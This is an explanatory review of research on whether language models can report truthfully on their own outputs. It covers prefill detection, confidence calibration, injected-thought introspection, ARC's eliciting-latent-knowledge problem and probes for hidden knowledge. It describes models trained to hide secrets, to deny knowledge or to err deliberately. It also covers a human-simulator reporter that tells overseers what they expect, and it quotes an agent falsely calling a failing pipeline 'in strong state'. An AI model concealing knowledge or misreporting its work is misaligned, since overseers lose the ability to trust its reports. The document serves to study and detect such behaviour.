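A prefill is text that someone places in a model's reply, which the model then continues as if it had written that text itself. Researchers know who wrote the prefill, so they can ask the model whether it did and check the answer.

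Asvin G. and Lindsey asked models to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The post-trained model tended to settle on one food before writing anything. If its reply then began with "Haggis is", its entropy was higher than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. This happened in all eight subjects they tried, but in the base model the entropy was lower than when it was asked to describe haggis.

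They next told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50 percent chance its reply had been prefilled and asked whether it had. On five topics, the model reliably said yes when given a short prefill. A model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and uses them later. When the researchers replaced the stored results for "think of a food" with those for "describe haggis", the model stopped saying that "haggis" was prefilled. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had freely chosen another food, the same replacement could make it say that its own answer was prefilled.

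The swap worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyse it. It also worked without the part along the entropy and surprise signals, and that part alone had no effect. So the model's verdict came from a different mechanism than its lower entropy. The model apparently compared the question with the answer only when it had to give a verdict.

The reasons a model gives for its verdict need separate checking. In one published transcript, Llama correctly reported a prefill in a reply about a color and explained that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". But in the subjects where the researchers swapped the stored results, the verdict depended on whether the topic matched the question. The prompt had told the model to look for changes of style, which may be why Llama gave style as its reason.

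*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment that led models to claim they had intended words they had not chosen. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a pattern representing bread to the hidden states the model had computed while reading the sentence, the model accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason for it. Patterns for other words did not have this effect, and neither did the bread pattern if he added it after the forced reply.

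The experiment is good evidence that the report depended on an earlier internal state and was not just a guess from the visible text, but the report was still false. Like the paper-mill witnesses in *Eibel*, the model sincerely gave a wrong account of where an idea came from, if "sincerely" can apply to a model.

Llama-3.1 was well behind the strongest models by 2026. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings, then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that argued for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned a reply it had written.

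Many of the successes depended on superficial clues. When the inserted text was reasoning, the model cited an odd structure in 97 percent of its correct detections, mainly a visible tag that it rarely writes in casual conversation. When the inserted text imitated samples of Opus's own replies, detection fell from 34 to 6 percent for reasoning and from 35 to 0 percent for the opening of an answer.

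GPT-5.2 and Gemini were also more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the work in it had succeeded, so a model that says it wrote a good proof may be judging the proof rather than remembering writing it. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

### Asking whether an answer is right

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) introduced two ways of asking a model about correctness. For P(True), the model proposes an answer and then gives the probability that it is true. For P(IK), short for "I know", the model estimates whether it can answer the question before proposing an answer. Larger models did well at P(True), and did better after seeing several of their own attempts. P(IK) was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

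Only P(True) is about an answer the model has already produced. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that reason at length before answering: confidence before the reasoning measures how solvable the problem is, and confidence afterwards should measure how likely this particular answer is to be right.

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if answers given 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. They discriminate if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and always states 60 percent confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such a model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Recognizing a correct result among many failures depends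 on discrimination.

Stated confidence does poorly at separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probabilities the models had given to the answer tokens. The ratings were much better at predicting whether the model would give the answer to the user. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

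This could happen automatically. If a model withholds every answer it rates below some threshold, its ratings will predict which answers it withholds, even if they reflect only evidence about the answer. Kumaran tested this by removing the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. A high rating here mostly shows that the model is ready to commit to its answer, just as doubt in the CRISPR case did not prove that an idea was incomplete.

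Programming is a tougher test, because programs are long and hidden tests can show whether they work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software problems. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted from finished code | AUROC before work | AUROC from finished code |
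|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the code did not help the reviewers and may have hurt, though the differences are too small to be sure with 100 problems. The researchers suspect that plausible-looking code reassured the reviewers. The reviewing copy had not written the code, so its judgment was closer to a second opinion from a model with the same training than to a report on its own output.

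Requiring reviewers to look for bugs made them up to 15 percentage points less overconfident. GPT's estimates, though, fell almost equally for working and failing code, by 0.11 and 0.12, so the requirement lowered its confidence without making it better at telling the two apart. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failing code, which suggests that they had found real faults, but the evidence for this is weaker.

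*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight more recent models on tasks in which an agent acts on its surroundings. All eight judged their progress more accurately after finishing than they had predicted it beforehand, but they generally still overstated how much they had completed.

Training can improve these reports. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that reduced confident errors without making the model's reasoning less accurate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) replaces a model's stated confidence with a probe's score and trains on the result. A model trained this way might give useful warnings even if the original version, which contained much the same information, did not.

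### Planted thoughts

Asking a model whether its answer is correct cannot show whether it consulted its internal state or just reread the answer. Lindsey tried to distinguish the two in his best-known experiment, first published in October 2025. He told Claude that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, then added the pattern for a concept on some trials and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named it, about 20 percent of the time. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. Adding the patterns did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions.

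Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argued that the model might be detecting something unusual without identifying its source as internal. They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the network unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B had few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also labelled the altered prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered all three explanations, Llama was near chance and Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Neither model could reliably distinguish interference with its internals from a change in its input.

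This weakens the original interpretation but doesn't refute it. The researchers could not test Claude because outside scientists cannot alter it in this way. They also concede that some prompts may produce hidden states so similar to those from an injection that no observer could tell them apart. And Lindsey had found that Claude models could often name a word injected while they read a sentence and still copy the sentence exactly, so they did not simply mistake the injection for text.

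Noticing an injected concept is also easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that models' wrong guesses were conceptually unrelated to the injected concept, as one would expect if the models detected a disturbance and then guessed what it was.

By contrast, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found no false positives across varied prompts and traced detection to particular features inside the network. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified components that control whether a model reports an injection and which position it names. These results show that internal events can cause accurate reports. Singh and colleagues had asked for such evidence, but they also want evidence of a separate process that monitors the model's other computations. A mechanism that detects unusual states might not be such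 a process.

The dispute matters less when a model reports on a proof or a molecule. A chemist can recognize a drug from a printout without being able to describe how. The dispute matters more when the report is about the past, such as "I knew the proof was right when I wrote it", because a model could produce that sentence by reading the proof now and inferring what it must have known.

### Leading questions

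Courts wanted records to support Johnson's testimony about ampicillin because he gave it after learning what was at stake. A model has no patent to win, but it can infer from a question which answer is expected. Suppose a researcher asks, "Did you realize that molecule 612 was an important drug?" The model can infer from the wording that 612 is an important drug and that having realized this would be to its credit. If the model says yes, the researcher should ask the same question about molecule 611 to see whether it agrees again.

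Some questions mainly make a model more likely to say yes. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of positive answers from 20 to 42 percent. Counting every yes as recognition would have given 21 successes in 50 answers, but only 2 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

Asking a model about its output can also prompt it to examine that output for the first time. Wang and colleagues found that letting Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its accuracy at detecting inserted reasoning from 72 to 96 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Asking whether the model had written every word, without mentioning tampering, worked less well than the standard question in every setting. Warning the model in advance raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points. In one setting, the warning also made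 the model back away from its usual preference in 12 percent of untampered conversations, up from 1 percent.

The improved answers may be correct, but the model formed them only when it was asked. Llama's check for prefills is the clearest example, since it seems to have run only when the model was about to give a verdict. The later x-rays of Heard's catalyst had the same limitation.

However, prompting doesn't always create the recognition a model reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's sensitivity to injected concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If the document had only encouraged the model to say yes, false alarms should have risen about as much. The model's intermediate layers had carried signs of the injection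 even when it denied the injection, so the document probably helped it report information it already held.

An unprompted remark in the original transcript avoids most of these problems because, like Hull's log entry about a second crystalline form, it was recorded before anyone asked. Models rarely make such remarks about authorship. When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue conversations containing replaced replies, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever objected unprompted, although several others could tell the difference when asked.

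Unprompted remarks can still be wrong. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, quotes an agent that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its method scored about 17 and the baseline scored 3,395. The agent had made similar remarks earlier, each after changing the code or starting a job rather than after checking a result. These remarks lacked the connection between result and belief that the court wanted in *Invitrogen*. If the agent had first compared the two scores and then written that the method was failing, the transcript would have recorded both the belief and the reason for it.

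## Eliciting latent knowledge, and tests on models with planted knowledge

Models' reports about their own output are often unreliable. One could try to train a model to give better reports, but trainers can only reward answers they can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained this problem with an imaginary vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

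An AI operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera's current view and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos. Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. One series might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place, and people would approve that video too. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera. This knowledge is latent because the video doesn't show the tampering.

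ARC considered adding a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The predictor and the people may describe the room differently. In ARC's example, the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, while people think in categories such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". One possible reporter, the direct translator, works like this:

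1. It takes the predictor's conclusions about what is at each position.
2. It finds the diamond among them.
3. It converts that position into a human category and answers the question.

Another possible reporter, the human simulator, ignores most of what the predictor has worked out:

1. It takes only the actions and the predicted video.
2. It works out what a person who saw them would believe.
3. It gives that belief as the answer.

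Here is how each would answer the question about the diamond:

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | diamond | no | yes |

The training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows, because people can't correctly label a fake they can't detect. Both reporters get all of these cases right, so adding more of them would not separate the two. Labelling a few undetected fakes would make things worse, because people would label them "yes" and training would then penalize the direct translator for being right.

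Christiano and his co-authors thought the most natural way for a reporter to answer might be to translate what the predictor had already worked out, but they had no argument that training would find this direct translator. They also did not claim that training would produce the human simulator. One proposed fix was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the direct translator distinguishes situations that look identical on camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter earns this reward by randomizing its behavior.

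### Labels for importance

Suppose researchers train a reporter to classify molecules as important or not, using 500 compounds with known histories, some of which became major drugs while others led to nothing useful. A direct translator would answer using the model's information about each compound, while a human simulator would give the answer a chemist would reach from the compound's entry. Both would give the same answers on the 500 training compounds because chemists already know how those turned out.

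They may disagree about molecule 612, whose importance a chemist might miss. Nobody has labeled 612, and once someone has, the reporter is no longer needed to point out its importance. Holding back 100 of the 500 compounds as a test would not help, since people have recognized the importance of those too. A reporter trained this way is therefore untested on the outputs where it would be most useful.

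Importance may also be a harder subject than the diamond. ARC chose questions about plain facts, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. A model might know, for instance, that 612 blocks its target enzyme, that it is safe, and that no other safe compound blocks that enzyme, without ever having combined these facts to conclude that 612 is important. A direct translator would then have no conclusion to translate.

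### The problem as a theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized ARC's argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They used causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect facts about the world, an agent's decisions and the score the agent receives. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent sees that fact before deciding.

In their example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so these are observable. Sunshine is latent because the reports do not mention it, though the AI can guess at it from the measurements. The developers see the same reports, so they cannot score an answer about sunshine against the truth, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

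An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the most probable value according to the agent's own model of the world, A:

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | observations), for every possible value y′

If a model gives molecule 612 a 60 percent chance of working, "it works" is an honest answer even if the molecule later fails. A training strategy consists of a training algorithm, a procedure for collecting data, and a scoring rule that depends only on what the developers can observe. An agent is robustly capable if it gets the best possible expected score however conditions change. To solve the problem, a training strategy must produce an agent that is robustly capable and honest.

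One encouraging theorem shows that if an agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones, so rewarding truth also rewards honesty. The problem is that an evaluator decides what counts as true. An agent could say whatever its evaluator believes, and Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a broader version of ARC's human simulator.

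If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will be an evaluation simulator. If Standard Oil's chemists had trained a reporter on their catalysts in 1950, before they recognized eta-alumina, the labels would have been predictably wrong for every batch that contained it, and the best-scoring reporter would have repeated Heard's oversight.

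The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer may correctly label every program in the training data but miss subtle faults in harder programs. During training, reporting what is true and reporting what the engineer believes produce the same answers. A strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents does not favor the honest one, so it may produce the evaluation simulator.

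This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows only that such a strategy cannot guarantee honesty. Real training methods may not be indifferent. They may favor simple solutions, and translating could be simpler than imitating a person. The theorem also does not rule out strategies that look inside the model instead of judging only its behavior.

One assumption is that the people and the agent divide the world into the same variables and agree on what each question refers to, which is doubtful when the question is whether a discovery matters. The encouraging theorem and the one about predictable mistakes also assume that the agent's answer affects only its score. But calling a molecule important could lead a company to develop it, and so help make it important.

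### Models that make errors for Bob

Researchers can get around the missing labels by planting knowledge. They train a fact or habit into a model, so they know the right answer and can see which methods recover it.

In an early example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so a model shown 21 + 34 = 65 should answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob. Training eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions produced 96 of these "quirky" models.

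The researchers then trained probes using only Alice's prompts. This recreates ARC's ambiguity, because in those prompts the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, and a probe could learn to track either. In Bob's prompts, where the two differ, probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

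To measure success, the researchers calculated how much of a gap in AUROC each probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's. The best method, which used the hidden states for both possible answers, recovered 89 percent of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which is a recovery of about 75 percent.

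This is good evidence that a probe trained on questions people can check may work on harder ones, even when the model's output is wrong. But the results varied by subject, from 40 percent on science questions to 92 percent on whether a review was positive. The researchers had also trained each model to give correct answers for Alice, so training had rewarded the distinction the probes were meant to detect. A model that generates molecules may have had no comparable training on importance.

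Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector built only from what the model's processing normally looked like on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. A detector like this would need no labels for importance, but it could show only that a model had processed molecule 612 unusually, not why.

### Models that keep secrets

The Bob models gave wrong answers openly, whereas the models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) were trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints. The group had introduced this game in a proof of concept, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*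 (2025). A second model followed an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing it. A third gave advice suited to the user's gender but denied knowing it.

A smaller model acted as auditor. It was given the type of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from one exchange, either unaided or with help from tools that read hidden states or methods that only changed the conversation. The table gives the best result for each family of methods when someone asked for the secret directly. The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, and those for the instruction are scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

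| Help for the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Reading hidden states | 4 | 52 | 87 |
| Changing the conversation | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The most successful changes were prefills, and prompts that had the model write the user's side of the conversation. Most of the gender and instruction secrets could be extracted without reading the hidden states, so it makes sense to try simpler methods before concluding that a model won't reveal something.

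The secret-word test shows a limitation of reading hidden states. Tools that do this raised the auditor's success from 42 to 85 percent when the model was giving ordinary hints, but barely helped when someone demanded the word. The researchers explain that a model can refuse without using the word, so the word may not be in its hidden states at that moment. Similarly, a model's weights could contain everything needed to recognize molecule 612 as a drug, while the hidden states it computed when printing the string contained no sign of this for a probe to find.

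### Tools that put hidden states into words

A probe reads one property chosen in advance. Some newer tools feed one model's hidden states into a second language model, a verbalizer, which can answer any question about them in ordinary language. But the verbalizer has its own knowledge. If the first model reads about the United States and the verbalizer answers a question about the currency with "dollar", the answer could have come from either model.

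*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods for putting a model's hidden states into words need those states to answer questions. On six sets of factual questions, a Llama model that saw only the original text, without the hidden states, scored 64 percent on average. A verbalizer trained to read hidden states also scored 64 percent, and an untrained method scored 38 percent.

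Next, the researchers trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented tastes. Verbalizers that had not seen the biographies scored zero on every question about them. The researchers then trained only the verbalizer on the biographies. A faithful verbalizer would have had nothing to report, but the two methods named people's favorite foods correctly 38 and 45 percent of the time. Each question had ten or fewer possible answers, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses. Even so, the invented foods must have come from the verbalizer, because the other model had never learned them.

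When a verbalizer's output describes molecule 612 as important, it may likewise reflect the verbalizer's own assessment of the molecule, like an expert's analysis of an old sample years later.

Li and colleagues used fairly small models and mostly question-and-answer tasks, and later verbalizers have done better. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on more varied tasks and tested them on the secret-keeping models. The verbalizers recovered the secret word only 21 percent of the time, but the best earlier tool that read hidden states recovered it 4 percent of the time. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. The verbalizers had never trained on hidden states from models with secrets, and the secret word was not in the text, so they could not have identified it from general knowledge and the prompt alone.

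### How a planted fact may differ from unrecognized importance

Planting knowledge in a model lets researchers test whether a method works at all, since a tool that misses a fact they put there deliberately may miss others. They can also check for false discoveries by running the tool on the original model, which has no secret. When Cywiński and colleagues did this, the results generally did not help the auditor. The encoded instruction was an exception, because the original model could already decode it to some extent.

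Success on planted facts is harder to interpret, because training on a narrow subject can make a fact unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden states of 33 models before and after such training. Even on the first few words of unrelated web text, the differences revealed what the training had been about. An AI investigator that could see these differences was over 30 times better at identifying specific details than one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the traces.

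This problem had affected the secret-keeping experiments. In their first version, summarized in a post also called *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, tools that read hidden states did best in one of the three settings. After the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training for the word and gender secrets, those tools no longer did best in any setting.

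Planted facts can also behave much like real knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on large sets of invented documents that supported false claims, for example that cakes bake at 450°F. When the claims were plausible, the models used them in related tasks and defended them in debate, and the models' hidden states for these claims resembled those for real knowledge. Claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could call it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

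*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoids planting knowledge by studying Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, so they evidently held the information. When the researchers asked these models to judge their own answers, they identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. The knowledge tested here is closer than planted knowledge to what a model picks up in ordinary training, but the researchers still needed an answer key to know which statements were false.

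Auditors looking for unrecognized importance have no known answer to check against. Unrecognized importance also differs from a planted secret word in ways that more careful training would not change. The word is a single fact that the model needs in order to give hints, and the auditor knows to ask for a word. A molecule's importance depends on how a large number of facts fit together, and a model can print the molecule without considering any of them.

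A closer test would use a model trained only on text from before a certain date, say 2005. Researchers would collect results published before then whose importance people recognized later, along with similar results that led nowhere. They would train the reporter on judgments made before 2005 and see whether it could tell the two groups apart. The later recognition would provide test labels that neither the model nor its trainers could have used. The test would still leave out any important result that people have yet to recognize.

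## What probes show about whether a model knows its answer is right

Researchers can study correctness without planting anything in a model. They ask it factual questions or have it write programs, mark the results, and train a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. Many of these probes work well, but it is harder to show that they find something the model's output doesn't already reveal, because what the output reveals depends on how thoroughly researchers examine it.

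### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition of knowledge that applies equally to a model's output and its internals. A model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For a single question,

K = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs

where each pair contains one correct answer and one wrong answer. Different wordings of the same answer count separately, since a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City".

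K depends on how one scores the answers. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks the answers better than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

Suppose a question has three correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes 12 pairs. A probe puts 10 pairs in the right order, so its K is 0.83. The best output score gets 7 right, for a K of 0.58. The relative gap is 3/7, or 43 percent.

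K is similar to AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question. A probe can get a high AUROC across a whole test just by detecting which questions are hard, which would not help it choose between two answers to one question.

The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used another language model to grade them. They added the reference answer when it was missing. They trained the probe on questions about other people and companies, so it could not have learned the tested facts in training.

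The probe beat all three external scores for every model and every kind of question. The average gap was 40 percent, but it ranged from 57 percent for Gemma to 14 percent for Llama. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
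| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe's ranking is perfect, but even its top answer scored below 0.5, and "Volvo" scored only slightly higher than "BMW Group". Someone with scores like these for a thousand molecules might rank one first and still have no good reason to think it works.

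On 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. A preference for text the model was likely to write can't explain these cases, because it would have counted against answers the model never wrote. The probe could have learned such a preference from its training, which paired the model's usual answer, when that was right, with wrong answers sampled more randomly.

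### A stronger output baseline

*Inside-Out* compared its probe with three output scores. A better output score might have narrowed the gap with the probe. Two versions of another study show how much the choice of output score can matter.

In the early version of *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 questions to calculate the average difference between the hidden state for the correct answer and the hidden states for the wrong ones. They treated this difference as a direction and scored new answers by how far their hidden states pointed along it. On a set of science questions, this method picked the right answer 66.5 percent of the time for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 44.4 percent for choosing the answer whose text the model assigned the highest probability.

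The revised abstract, from October 2026, covers 12 models and reaches the opposite conclusion. The direction still beat cloze scoring, which uses the probability of each answer's text, in 34 of 36 model-benchmark pairs. But it did worse than the best output baseline on every benchmark except one. That baseline shows the model the options with letters and reads the probability of each letter.

Cloze scoring is a weak test because the probability of a phrase also depends on its length and how common it is. "BMW" may score well just because people write it often. Lettered options remove most of this problem, since every answer is a single letter. They also let the model compare the options before choosing, which gives this method some advantage over the direction, since the direction scores each answer separately.

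The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) notes that models can be confidently wrong on these questions, so output probabilities are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. A direction calculated from labelled examples may do better because the model represents which answers are true, or because the examples reveal what popular misconceptions have in common.

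The choice of baseline could explain much of the apparent conflict with Gekhman and colleagues. None of their three output scores shows the model the candidate answers side by side. Their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but a study can try only a few. They call their results a lower bound because a better probe might find more hidden knowledge, but a better output score could also reduce the amount measured. If scoring the answers as lettered options ordered 9 of the 12 pairs in my earlier example correctly, the gap would fall from 43 to 11 percent.

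Their own results also suggest this. P(True) was the best of the three output scores in every comparison, and Llama's gap is small mainly because P(True) worked well for it.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) goes further and argues that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. The study asked models whether answers were valid and measured how strongly they preferred "yes" to "no". Suppose a model's preference for "yes" is about 5 for valid answers and 3 for invalid ones. It says "yes" every time, but raising the threshold from 0 to 4 would separate the two groups perfectly. This preference alone ranked answers with AUROCs of 0.887 to 0.980. A probe improved the AUROC by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion.

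This can't be the whole explanation, since P(True) closely resembles the yes-or-no preference and still did worse than the probe in *Inside-Out*. The tasks also differed, since one study used a controlled test with exact labels and the other used obscure facts. And *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes consistently beat models' own choices even on multiple-choice questions, though those probes had the advantage of being trained on labelled questions.

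### How much hidden states add

A fairer comparison trains a classifier on the output too. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this for two models on cybersecurity questions. In one task, the model had to recall the official identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and an answer was wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The other task was multiple choice. The output classifier used the answer itself, its length and format, the wording of the response, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. The researchers then added hidden states and measured the change in AUROC:

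| Model and task | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.0596 |

For Qwen, the identifiers in the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.944 for the hidden states, so the hidden states could add almost nothing. Removing the token probabilities and agreement signals made the hidden states' contribution look larger but made the combined detector worse. For Llama, which often explained its choice, including the full response in the output classifier cut the gain from adding hidden states from 0.0596 to 0.0387. The gain therefore depends partly on how much of the output the researchers used.

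These results are stronger evidence against hidden knowledge than against knowledge in general. If a model's token probabilities already separate right answers from wrong ones, the model has information about correctness in a place that directly affects what it writes.

Hidden states may add more information when a model's written answers are crude. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, asked models for statistics about US counties, such as the share of mortgages in arrears. For familiar figures such as population, the written answers were at least as accurate as a linear model trained on the hidden states. For rarer statistics, the linear model was much more accurate, partly because the written answers clustered on a few values.

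It is less clear that the language model knew those statistics. On data about US companies, hidden states computed from the company's name alone worked about as well as those from a prompt that asked for the particular figure. The hidden states may have held general information about each company, and the linear model may have learned to estimate the figure from it. Similarly, a probe could combine facts about molecule 612 into a verdict the language model had never reached.

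### Predicting success before there is an answer

Some probes predict whether an answer will be right before the model writes it. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave a Qwen model 444 programming tasks and read its hidden state at the end of each prompt. A probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the part of the hidden states that prompt length could predict, the probe still reached 0.842.

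The tasks ranged from easy to hard, but the study did not control for difficulty in general. A short prompt can describe a hard problem, and a probe that detected hard problems would do well. The probe was also applied before the model had written a program, so its score is a forecast, like the estimates that models give before attempting a question. The score would be the same for a correct program and a faulty one written in reply to the same prompt.

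Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared such forecasts with predictions based on the question. On a set of 784 factual questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B beat the best question-based predictor of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between test runs. On another set, the advantage was 4.4 points for the same model but 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Size does not explain the difference, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained only 5.8 points. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from training, because Llama's developers had included a stage that taught the model to decline questions it tended to get wrong. If so, finding a correctness signal in one model is weak evidence that another model has one.

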